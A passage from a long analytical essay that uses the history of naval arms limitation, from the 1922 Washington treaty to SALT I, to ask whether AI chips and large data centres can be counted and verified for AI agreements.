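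Merchant conversions also did better than their speed suggests. The *Junyo*'s aircraft fought in the Battle of Santa Cruz, where the United States lost the *Hornet*, a purpose-built carrier. In the Atlantic, groups built around escort carriers were very successful at hunting submarines. The hardest test came in October 1944, when a Japanese force that included the *Yamato* surprised six escort carriers off the Philippine island of Samar. Japanese gunfire sank one of them, the *Gambier Bay*. But the escorting destroyers and aircraft from this and other nearby groups fought so hard that the Japanese turned back after losing three heavy cruisers. Any of the six carriers would have been helpless in a gun battle, but they could fight with their aircraft instead.

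A better objection is that the hull was not the scarce part of a carrier. By the time the *Zuiho* sank in October 1944, Japan had so few trained pilots left that it used the ship and three other carriers mainly as decoys. Small carriers also depended on equipment such as catapults, which let American escort carriers launch heavy aircraft from a short deck. Japanese carriers had no catapults. A government planning to convert liners in secret would still have needed aircraft, pilots and practice, which a rival could have looked for. But navies could train pilots ashore or on the carriers they were allowed, and the treaty did not limit how many they trained.

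So the premise holds for battleships but not for carriers. This matters because Hughes's advisers took the battleship to be the measure of naval strength, and the negotiators built their treaty around a ship that no merchant yard could supply. Within twenty years the carrier had replaced it, and the world's merchant fleets held hundreds of hulls that could be converted into carriers. American carrier aircraft sank the *Musashi* in October 1944 and the *Yamato* in April 1945, without an American battleship firing at either.

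## Whether countability was necessary or sufficient for agreement

Countability did not guarantee agreement. Rivals could count battleships in 1912, when Britain and Germany failed to agree on limiting them, and in 1936, when Japan refused to keep limiting them. It is harder to say whether the powers could have agreed without countability, because that depends on what governments did about weapons they could not count.

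A condition is sufficient for agreement if states always agree when it holds, and necessary if they never agree when it is missing. One clear exception refutes either claim. A factor that helps only makes agreement more likely, so a few exceptions are weak evidence against it, and testing it takes many cases. The middle column of the table refers to unilateral monitoring, without inspectors.

| Weapon and date | Could rivals count it unaided? | Did they agree to limit it? |
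|---|---|---|
| Argentine and Chilean warships, 1902 | Yes | Yes |
| British and German dreadnoughts, 1909–1912 | Finished ships yes, future ones no | No |
| Capital ships, 1922 | Yes | Yes |
| New Pacific fortifications, 1922 | Large works only | Yes |
| Aircraft and armies, 1921–1934 | No | No |
| Cruisers, 1927 | Yes | No |
| Cruisers, 1930 | Yes | Britain, the United States and Japan did; France and Italy did not |
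| Capital ships, 1936 | Yes | Not with Japan |
| Long-range missiles, 1964 | Disputed | No |
| Long-range missiles, 1972 | Yes | Yes |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | No | Yes |

### Countable ships and no agreement

Britain and Germany were competing to build warships from around 1902, according to *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982). In 1906 Britain completed the *Dreadnought*, whose ten 12-inch guns and turbine engines made older battleships obsolete, and navies began to rank themselves by how many ships of her type they had. Germany published its building programme as law, which provided for four such ships a year from 1908 to 1911.

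In the winter of 1908–09 the Admiralty came to suspect that Germany was secretly speeding up its shipbuilding. It had learned that two German yards had received orders before the Reichstag voted the money, and that Krupp, which made the guns and armour, had greatly enlarged its works. A navy that stockpiled guns and turrets could start its ships late and still finish them early. In March 1909 the British government told Parliament that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. The Admiralty had asked for six new ships, and ministers who wanted to save money had offered four. After a public outcry Britain built eight. In the spring of 1912 Germany had nine dreadnoughts in service.

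The Admiralty had counted the ships correctly but made a bad forecast from contracts and factory capacity, because a ship on order has no clear starting point. Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, suggested letting each country's naval attaché see the ships under construction in the other's yards, but Germany declined. So the British government had wanted something close to inspection in 1909, although in 1932 it thought it "clearly unnecessary" to inspect the number of ships.

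This makes 1909 an imperfect example of a countable weapon. The talks of 1912 are a better one, because by then the scare had passed and each side knew the other's strength well. In February the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to seek a settlement. Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality if Germany found itself in a war it had not started. Britain would promise only not to join an unprovoked attack on Germany, fearing that a wider promise would leave France exposed. Germany would delay three extra battleships but not cancel them. A month later Winston Churchill, then First Lord of the Admiralty, publicly proposed that both countries skip a year of building, and Germany refused. Inspectors could not have saved these talks, because the governments disagreed about alliances.

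At Geneva in 1927 the Americans, British and Japanese knew roughly how many cruisers each had. Hall found that the makers of the naval treaties did not see verification as a difficult problem. The three countries disagreed about how many cruisers each navy should have. The Admiralty wanted 25 to work with the battle fleet and 45 to protect trade. To work out what other navies needed for trade, it compared how much merchant shipping each country had at sea on one day in April 1926, and how far it was travelling. This gave a total of 70 cruisers for Britain, 47 for the United States and 21 for Japan. The Americans wanted a low limit on total tonnage, the same for them as for Britain.

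Hilary Jones, the American admiral, refused to discuss more than 400,000 tons of cruisers and claimed the right to 25 large cruisers of 10,000 tons each. This surprised the American secretary of state, who knew of plans for only eighteen. By American calculations, Britain's last offer came to at least 426,000 tons, with 120,000 in twelve large cruisers and 306,000 in 58 small ones. The totals were less than 7 per cent apart. But Jones's large cruisers would have used 250,000 tons, leaving 150,000 for small ones, about half of what Britain wanted for them.

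Lisio (2014) writes in *Inside the Geneva Naval Arms Control Conference* that President Calvin Coolidge ended the conference rather than accept a British demand to give up 8-inch guns on all future cruisers. Hall also blames the British cabinet. Churchill, by then in charge of the Treasury, and Admiral Beatty both resisted equality with the United States, and Lord Cecil, one of the chief British delegates, resigned over the failure. Both accounts attribute the failure to what each navy wanted, which better information about cruisers would not have changed.

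Japan's delegates walked out of the second London conference on 15 January 1936, after Britain and the United States refused to accept a "common upper limit" for all three navies. According to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute, years of bargaining over ratios had turned navies into measures of national status, which made an inferior ratio harder for Japan to bear. When Japan walked out, its rivals still knew how many battleships it had, because the treaties had named them all and Japan had completed none since. Japan laid down the *Yamato* behind screens only in November 1937, so the secrecy around that ship cannot explain why the talks failed.

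These cases rule out sufficiency.

### Countable ships and agreement

Argentina and Chile came close to war over their border in the Andes around 1900, and both were buying warships they could hardly afford. In May 1902 they agreed to submit such disputes to arbitration by the British king and to limit their navies for five years. Chile gave up two battleships under construction in Britain, and Argentina gave up two armoured cruisers under construction in Italy. Britain bought the battleships and Japan bought the cruisers. Neither Argentina nor Chile could build large warships at home, so each could keep track of what the other had ordered by watching a few European shipyards.

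The agreement is arguably the closest precedent for Washington, and it had the same mixture of causes. The ships were countable, but both governments were also short of money and had just found a way to settle the dispute the ships were meant for. After the agreement lapsed, Brazil ordered dreadnoughts, and Argentina and Chile followed.

The London treaty of 1930 allows a better comparison because it limited cruisers, which negotiators at Geneva had failed to agree on three years earlier. Britain accepted 339,000 tons, 87,000 fewer than in its last offer at Geneva. The United States accepted 323,500 tons and Japan 208,850. Cruisers had not become any easier to count since 1927, and their tonnage was still hard to measure.

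The changes were mostly political and economic. The American stock market had crashed, and governments were looking for ways to spend less. Britain and the United States had new leaders, Ramsay MacDonald and Herbert Hoover, who trusted each other and wanted a success. According to Hall, they also had senior admirals who were prepared to accept civilian decisions. The last obstacle was Japan's demand for 70 per cent of American strength. The U.S. Naval Institute account describes how an American senator and a Japanese ambassador privately worked out a compromise. Japan's final strength in heavy cruisers would be only a little over 60 per cent of America's, but the Americans would build theirs slowly enough for Japan to have 72 per cent in 1935.

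France and Italy attended the same conference and did not accept the cruiser limits, although their cruisers were as easy to count as everyone else's. Italy insisted on equality with France, and France refused.

### Aircraft and armies

The best evidence that countability mattered comes from the weapons that the same governments did not limit. At Washington a committee of experts extended Hughes's objection to limits on naval aircraft, that builders could easily adapt commercial types, to aircraft in general. It made an exception only for airships, which were few and enormous. (The powers did not limit airships either.)

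Coe and Vaynman found the same reasoning in British records. Officials wrote of "the narrow line between commercial and military aviation" and noted that limits would be easier if the two developed on different lines. In *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era*, which Coe and Vaynman quote, Kaufman (1990) says that the Americans ruled out direct limits because nobody could verify where the civilian aircraft industry ended and military use began. An observer might count the bombers on an airfield, but not the airliners that could become bombers or the factories that could switch to making them.

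Armies posed a similar problem. A foreign attaché could estimate how many soldiers were in barracks, but countries with conscription also had many trained men in civilian jobs. One British paper pointed out that in an emergency France could draft as many skilled mechanics as its air force needed, without paying to train them in peacetime. Another concluded that all German men of military age were potential soldiers.

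Coe and Vaynman do not claim that such limits were impossible to check. The Allies had used inspectors to enforce limits on the German army and air force after 1918, and British and French officials thought the system had worked. But Britain would not accept inspections itself. It had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help defend France, and ministers feared that inspectors would show the French how little help Britain could give. By this account, the failure required both that governments could not check the limits from outside and that at least one of them would not let inspectors in.

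Vaynman and Volpe rate military aircraft as easy to distinguish from civilian ones, which is hard to reconcile with what British and American officials said in 1921. But they cover a much longer period, and by the Cold War a jet fighter no longer looked much like an airliner. Aircraft were still small and mobile enough to make inspection useful. A 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited combat aircraft and armoured vehicles, and allowed inspections restricted in time and place. States can therefore limit weapons that are hard to count from outside if they are willing to let each other inspect them.

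Hall gives further reasons why ships were easier to limit than armies or aircraft. Only a few countries had important navies, whereas every country had an army. Factories could turn out rifles and aircraft much faster than yards could build ships. Quarrels across land borders also tended to be more bitter than rivalry over trade at sea. Hall adds that merchant ships could not readily be converted for naval use, which was true if the aim was a battleship but not if it was a carrier. Ships and aircraft differed in so many ways that we cannot isolate the effect of countability by comparing them. But officials said at the time that they left aircraft out partly because they could not tell civilian from military ones.

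### Agreements on things that were hard to check

Article XIX of the Washington treaty barred Britain, Japan and the United States from building or enlarging fortifications and naval bases on most of their Pacific islands. Hawaii was exempt, and the British had the boundary drawn to leave out Singapore. The treaty named every battleship that a navy could keep, but it did not list the guns, docks and fuel stores already on the islands, so rivals had no agreed baseline for detecting an increase. Guns and mines are also easy to hide on an island that foreigners cannot visit.

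This is only a partial exception, because a base for a battle fleet needs dry docks, workshops and huge fuel tanks, and nobody could have built these secretly at a busy port such as Manila or Hong Kong. Japan had the most to fear from new bases and could watch both ports. The Americans had a harder time watching Japan. They worried in particular about the islands that Japan governed for the League of Nations, where a separate rule banned fortifications. In 1923 an American Marine officer, Earl Ellis, died in Palau while spying on the islands. The United States had signed the treaty anyway, probably because Congress was unlikely to pay for the bases that the treaty ruled out.

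The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a much clearer exception. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons, but has no inspectors. A state that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. A vaccine laboratory can use much of the same equipment to make weapons, and neither satellites nor attachés could reveal what was going on inside.

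The parties signed the Biological Weapons Convention because they seemed to be giving up little. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, having decided that nuclear weapons made them unnecessary. The Soviet Union then built the largest secret biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Vaynman and Volpe treat the convention as a flawed exception that supports their theory, because states signed it without being able to verify compliance.

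This is a fair reading, but it changes the claim. The convention refutes the theory if countability is necessary for any agreement, but is evidence for it if countability is necessary only for an agreement that rivals can trust. People who call countability a precondition rarely say which of these they mean.

### Counting missile silos

Long-range nuclear missiles seem to offer a test, because countability changed while the two rivals stayed the same. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on such missiles and demanded inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. In 1972 the two countries signed SALT I, the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement, which froze the number of missile launchers and relied on each side's own satellites to check compliance. It allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054.

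Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites. In a 2021 essay for CSBA, an American defence think tank, the former Pentagon official Eric Edelman also credits satellites and spy planes with making the agreements of the 1970s possible. Vaynman and Volpe think that changes in the rockets mattered more. In 1962 American intelligence could already find the main Soviet launch sites but had trouble telling missiles from space rockets, because both used the same boosters and launch pads. By the early 1970s missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. Jane Vaynman co-wrote both papers, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis. On either account, the Americans dropped their demand for inspections once they could count launchers without help.

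The balance of power also changed between 1964 and 1972. In 1964 the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, and a freeze would have preserved its lead. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up, and CSBA's essay adds that the Vietnam War had given President Richard Nixon a strong reason to save money. The Soviet leaders might well have rejected the 1964 freeze even if both sides could have verified it perfectly. SALT I therefore shows that countable launchers made an agreement possible without inspectors, but not that they caused it.

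### Other explanations of the Washington treaty

Historians of the 1922 treaty usually start with why governments wanted it, and they have four main answers.

One explanation for the agreement is money. Maurer and Maurer (2023) report in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* that the British economy shrank by 9.7 per cent in 1921, a fall it did not match until 2020. Britain also had enormous war debts, and since 1919 its armed forces had been required to plan as if there would be no great war for ten years. In Japan, the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, had designed the 8-8 fleet himself, but he said that there was "no chance" of building it and that he wanted to scrap it. Costlow concludes from such evidence that arms control usually ratifies decisions governments have already made. On this view, much of the fleet that the treaty abolished would not have been built even without it.

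Cost explains the timing better than countability does. Battleships were countable throughout, but the agreements came in 1922 and 1930, when governments were desperate to economise. By the mid-1930s, according to the U.S. Naval Institute account, politicians had begun to see spending on warships as a way to revive the economy. Cost may also explain part of the difference between ships and aircraft, since one battleship cost as much as many hundreds of aircraft. But armies were expensive too, and governments mostly cut them without a treaty.

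Domestic politics explains why the United States acted first. Maurer and Maurer describe how Senator William Borah pushed a resolution through Congress asking for a naval conference, which forced President Warren Harding to act. Harding then needed a plan bold enough to take back control of the issue. This accounts for the scale of Hughes's opening offer, which nothing about the ships can explain. Domestic politics also helped end the system. Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, won approval for the 1930 treaty, but an assassin shot him soon afterwards and he died of his wounds. Opponents of the treaty then drove its supporters out of senior posts in the navy.

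Political settlement is the explanation that fits the widest range of cases. In *Sunken Treaties*, Goldman (1994) distinguishes arms control that also tries to resolve the underlying conflict from arms control that only sets technical limits. The Washington conference also tried to resolve the conflict. Britain and Japan gave up their alliance, which had alarmed the Americans, in return for a four-power agreement to consult in a crisis. Nine powers promised to respect China's territory and keep its trade open. Above all, Japan accepted a smaller battle fleet because the ban on new bases made it harder for the American and British fleets to reach Japan.

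The same explanation fits Argentina and Chile in 1902, and the failure of Haldane's mission, which offered Germany no settlement it would accept. It also helps to explain why the naval limits did not long survive Japan's conquest of Manchuria in 1931. But it fits the Geneva conference of 1927 less well, because Britain and the United States failed to agree there although they had no quarrel likely to lead to war. The Pacific settlement also resolved less than it appeared to. Costlow notes that Japan began to treat war with the United States as inevitable in its defence policy just as the treaty came into force.

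The strategist Colin Gray, whom CSBA's essay discusses, made a more pessimistic version of this argument. He thought that the states most in need of arms control were the least able to agree on it, because the conflicts that made them arm also kept them from agreeing. If he was right, the powers at Washington could limit battleships largely because they were not close to war.

American leverage is the remaining explanation, and Costlow and Maurer and Maurer both emphasize it. Harding said privately that if the other powers refused to agree, the United States would go ahead and race them. Britain's chancellor of the exchequer, Austen Chamberlain, had "little doubt" that the Americans would win. When Katō asked naval leaders in Tokyo whether to insist on 70 per cent of American strength, they replied that Japan could not compete with the United States in numbers and would have to accept less.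 American leverage therefore explains why Japan settled for 60 per cent. Countability cannot explain that, because an attaché could count American battleships just as well whether the ratio was 60, 70 or 100 per cent.

However, leverage depended on whether the threat of a naval race was believable. The more the American public wanted to save money, the less likely Congress was to pay for a race. Maurer and Maurer answer that a foreign refusal would have let Harding push a naval build-up through Congress. That may be so, but the threat failed in 1927. According to the U.S. Naval Institute account, Admiral Jones warned the Japanese before the Geneva talks that America could draw on "unlimited wealth" in an arms race, and the conference ended without a treaty. In the 1930s Japan's naval leaders decided that American wealth would not matter if politicians there were unwilling to spend it.

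These explanations account much better than countability for why governments wanted an agreement, when they wanted it and who got the better terms. But they explain little about why it covered battleships and not aircraft. American factories could have outbuilt Japan in aircraft too, and the voters who wanted disarmament wanted it beyond the sea as well. Countability, together with the lack of a civilian counterpart, explains this choice better than anything else. It does not explain why the powers left out cruisers and submarines in 1922, since rivals could count those reasonably well. The powers left them out because Britain wanted its cruisers and France wanted its submarines.

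### Is "precondition" the right word?

The claim that arms control requires countable weapons is too strong. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention even though they could not check compliance, and under the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, inspectors made up for what outsiders could not count. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that, without inspectors, rivals who would gain from cheating are unlikely to keep a limit for long unless they can detect each other's important violations. Countability was one way to detect violations, and it was the main one for battleships.

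Even the narrow claim rests on very few cases. Most of the naval ones involve the same countries within fifteen years, and the later conferences were attempts to extend or save the first treaty, so they are not independent tests. Vaynman and Volpe have a larger sample, but only five of their technologies are both hard to distinguish from civilian ones and widely used: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. States reached an agreement on one of these, biotechnology. If these features made no difference and states had a 40 per cent chance of limiting any technology, the probability of one agreement or none in five would be 0.6⁵ + 5 × 0.4 × 0.6⁴, or about 34 per cent, so this record could easily have arisen by chance.

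Governments also choose what to negotiate about, and this can hide the effect of countability. Suppose there are ten countable types of weapon and ten uncountable ones. Governments hold talks on all ten countable types and agree to limit five. They think talks are worth trying on only two of the uncountable types, and agree to limit one. Somebody who studied only the negotiations would find that half succeeded in each group and conclude that countability did not matter, even though the countable types were five times as likely to be limited.

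Negotiators can also err by choosing a unit because it is easy to count. SALT I limited launchers because satellites could see silos but could not count the missiles in storage or the warheads on each missile. Both sides went on adding warheads to the missiles in those launchers. SALT I also banned deliberate concealment that would interfere with the other side's monitoring, so the launchers were countable partly because the two governments had agreed to keep them so.

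## Counting AI chips and data centres

Like SALT I, most proposals for limiting AI use a unit that is easier to count than what they are meant to control. Outsiders cannot photograph an AI model's capabilities, so the proposals count the equipment that companies need to build and run models, either AI chips (processors specialised for this work) or the data centres that house them.

An AI chip fits in one hand, while the largest data centres draw as much power as a city. The table compares both with capital ships on the five premises.

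| Premise | Capital ship in 1922 | AI chip in 2026 | Large AI data centre in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 70 on the treaty's lists | Many millions | 99 on the best public list |
| Large | 12,600 to 41,200 tons | No | Up to 1,246 megawatts |
| Slow to build | About three years | Months, in a factory that takes years to build | Under two years |
| Visible | Yes, unless screened | No | Yes, above roughly 10 megawatts |
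| No civilian counterpart | True | False | False |

### A ton for computing power

AI chips vary in power as much as warships did, so a plain count of them means little. Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes open data on the industry, adds them up in H100-equivalents. The H100, made by the American company Nvidia, was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the conversion:

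H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak operations per second ÷ the H100's)

An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion simple arithmetic operations on 8-bit numbers a second. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Like standard displacement, this measure is a convention for adding unlike things, and it starts from a figure that the maker supplies. Chipmakers have less room to lie than navies did, because they sell to customers who test what they buy. But the measure leaves out memory and fast links to other chips, which a chip also needs. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li 2026) proposes an index that includes both. The choice of measure matters because the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its computing power grew only 2.6 times, according to Jason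 Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

Nvidia has designed chips to fit American export limits, much as navies designed cruisers to fit treaty limits. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales lists several that it designed for sale to China. The H800 did arithmetic as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, which kept it within the 2022 rules. The two chips count the same in H100-equivalents. The American government banned the H800 in October 2023. Nvidia then sold China the H20, a much weaker chip, until the government stopped those sales in April 2025.

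It is also unclear which lower-end chips belong in the category. Epoch AI leaves out Nvidia's gaming processors, although some people use them for AI work. Battleships had no equivalent to these cheaper processors, which are in millions of homes.

### How many there are

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of ways to enforce AI agreements, puts the world's stock at 20.2 million AI chips. It takes the figure from Epoch AI but gets the unit wrong. Epoch AI's figure is the number of H100-equivalents sold through 2025, which differs from the number of physical chips because newer chips count for more than one unit each. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which has Google's chips manufactured, shipped about 800,000 of them. Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that the number of chips had risen by about 65 per cent in three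 months, while their computing power had doubled.

The Washington treaty named 70 capital ships, so there were about 290,000 H100-equivalents for each ship at the end of 2025. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If the total grows at the same rate, it will reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, or some 720,000 for each ship.

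Large numbers make AI chips harder to count, but one secret chip would not matter the way one secret battleship would have. A monitor can therefore miss many chips, but missing one per cent of 20.2 million would leave about 200,000 uncounted, as many as the world's largest AI data centre held in February 2025.

Most of the chips have known owners. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to particular companies. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

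Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They offer that figure as a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. It is a judgement rather than a calculation, and the limit is very high, since the largest known data centre in the world had only 760,000 H100-equivalents at the end of May 2026.

### Counting at the factory

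AI chips have the same kind of bottleneck as a battleship's armour and turrets, and a much tighter one. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the supply chain:

- ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light.
- TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processors. It also dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory.
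- Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

Inspectors at a few dozen sites could therefore see nearly every new AI chip before it shipped. Koopmanschap and Barten also think nobody could currently build a secret factory for the most advanced chips, because these factories are too large and complex.

Without inspectors, outsiders can still estimate production from company accounts. Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing, which totalled $111 billion between February and October 2025. It splits this revenue among chip models, using what Nvidia tells investors, and then divides each model's share by an average price. At $30,000 a chip, for example, $111 billion would buy 3.7 million chips.

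Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation through October 2025, not counting China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Blackwell estimate was about 15 per cent too low. Germany understated the displacement of the *Bismarck* by a similar percentage, but the error in the chip count was 460,000 chips.

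That is a good result for an outsider, but it depended on a company that publishes its accounts. Epoch AI relies on analysts' estimates for Huawei, the main Chinese producer. For most chips, the upper end of Epoch AI's 90 per cent confidence interval is about twice the lower end.

Huawei's supply of memory also gives a way to estimate an upper limit on its output. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia had 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its output of computing power would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. But Epoch AI expects the memory ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese factories expand. The supply chain will then be somewhat harder to watch from a few friendly countries.

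The existing stock of AI chips is harder to count than production, because owners resell chips, move them and eventually throw them away. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers for somebody else. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its count, although it estimates a chip's usual working life at three to six years.

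Koopmanschap and Barten suggest dealing with old and new chips separately, much as the Washington treaty did with ships. If a register recorded every new chip at the factory, investigators would have to search for unregistered ones only once, when the agreement began.

How much the old stock matters would then depend on how far the agreement limited production. If the stock kept multiplying by 2.5 each year, chips from before the register would make up 40 per cent of the total after one year and 16 per cent after two. But if a treaty stopped production, the old chips would remain the world's entire stock, and a hidden group of them would keep its share of the total until it wore out.

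### Smuggled and rented chips

Export controls are the nearest thing to a test of whether governments can keep track of chips. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled the server makers Dell and Supermicro about where servers containing restricted Nvidia chips were going (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*).

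Such a case is evidence that what happens to chips can differ from the recorded sale, but it doesn't show how many chips are smuggled in total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its figures for China. Smuggled chips still appear in Nvidia's revenue, so the world total can be right while the Chinese total is too low, and a treaty between rivals would depend on the national figures.

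Registers and location checks are meant to close this gap. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements, of which seven include a register of chip locations and six include production tracking. Only two include measures to detect illegal chip trade, which is odd, since a register lists only reported chips.

A location check could show whether a registered chip is where its owner says. Brass and Aarne, whom Koopmanschap and Barten cite, wrote about such checks in 2024. In the usual design, a trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the computer. This is precise enough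 to distinguish a chip in Texas from one in Shanghai, but not to show which side of a nearby border a chip is on.

A rival can also use a chip remotely, which even a perfect register of chip locations would not show. Dodge and Hochberg cite a Reuters review of more than fifty Chinese tender documents, which found at least eleven organisations seeking to use restricted American chips over the internet through cloud services. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses such computing power unless it requires cloud companies to identify their customers.

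Renting is normal in the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, own very little of the hardware they use. Colossus 1, a large data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. The owner of a data centre is therefore a much poorer guide to its user than a battleship's flag was in 1922.

### The nearest thing to a battleship

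Large data centres fit the naval comparison better. Colossus 2, also in Memphis, was the biggest on Epoch AI's list in late November 2026, with about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. Its computers could draw 1,246 megawatts, about as much as a mid-sized American city. The 99 sites on the list have a combined power capacity of 20.4 gigawatts including cooling, almost twice New York City's peak demand.

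According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, whereas a battleship took three. This gives a rival less time to discover a site during construction. If the chance of discovery were 5 per cent each month, a rival would have a 71 per cent chance of finding the site within 24 months and an 84 per cent chance within 36. The 5 per cent is an invented figure, and the monthly chance should be far higher for a very large site because free satellite images show when builders clear the land.

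Data centres are less discrete than ships, however. A battleship could not fight until it was nearly complete, but a data centre starts work as soon as its first building opens. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, had computing power equivalent to about 130,000 H100 chips in September 2025, 250,000 that December and just over a million by late November 2026. A treaty that counted data centres only once they were complete would have left this one out while it was among the most powerful in the world.

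It is also unclear where one data centre ends and the next begins. Epoch AI counts buildings with the same owner or operator as one site if they are near each other, generally less than 10 kilometres apart, whether or not they share a network. Companies have linked separate campuses to work as one, though so far on a smaller scale than the largest single sites.

Data-centre plans are an unreliable guide to what will be finished by a given date, as German shipbuilding orders were in 1909. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio to reach a million H100-equivalents by October, but in late November Epoch still listed the site at 770,000.

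*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an early census by outsiders, covered 10 to 20 per cent of the world's computing power. Epoch AI's later list of data centres has grown quickly.

| Date | Sites on Epoch AI's list | Estimated share of the world's AI computing power |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | about 15% |
| March 2026 | not stated | 26% |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| December 2026 | about 99 | 46% |

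Koopmanschap and Barten give the share as 15 per cent of the 20.2 million. That percentage is out of date. It comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which applied it to an older total of roughly 15 million. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres gives the newest figure, 46 per cent on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79 per cent.

The best public list may still be missing more than half of the computing power it sets out to count. No navy in 1922 had such a large gap in its count of a rival's battleships. But most of the missing computing power is probably not hidden. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and says that many centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount. A few well-known companies own most of the chips, and under an agreement their governments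 could require them to report what they own.

The list also has more information about the United States than about its rivals. Most of the sites are American, and Epoch AI finds many of its details in building and air-quality permits that local governments put online. An intelligence agency looking at China would have few such documents, but it would have spies, intercepted messages and better satellites.

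### Estimating power from the outside

Having found a site, an observer has to work out how much computing it can do. Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment gives a good indication of the power. Epoch AI counts the cooling units in satellite photographs, estimates each one's capacity from features such as the number and width of its fans, and calculates:

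power of the computers = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for other sources of heat

At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts saw seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling-water flow given in a permit implies a capacity of about 212 megawatts.

The method can also go badly wrong. When Epoch AI mistook the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch thinks its estimates of computing power are within a factor of 1.3 of the truth 80 per cent of the time for the largest sites, and within a factor of 1.5 for the others. The attachés in Tokyo who put the *Yamato* at 45,000 tons were wrong by a factor of 1.4, so modern analysts with satellites judge size about as well as the attachés did, even though the attachés were looking at a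 ship behind screens.

Power is also only a proxy for computing, because some chips do far more with each watt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Chinese data centre in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. That is about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 1,180 at Colossus 2. An observer who compared the two sites only by their cooling would put the Chinese one at 14 per cent of Colossus 2, but its computing power is closer to 5 per cent. The observer would also need to know what kind of chip is inside, which a photograph of the roof does not show.

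### Below ten megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. At that size the cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. At about 1 megawatt the cooling equipment looks much like that on many ordinary commercial buildings, and at about 100 kilowatts the site has no distinctive outward sign.

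Electricity records have a similar limit. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, unlike most businesses, but cryptocurrency mines do too, and the American government has identified 137 of them in the United States. Reading the records also requires the power company's help, which a foreign government could not rely on getting.

The figure of 10 megawatts rests on very little evidence. It comes from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they depend on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

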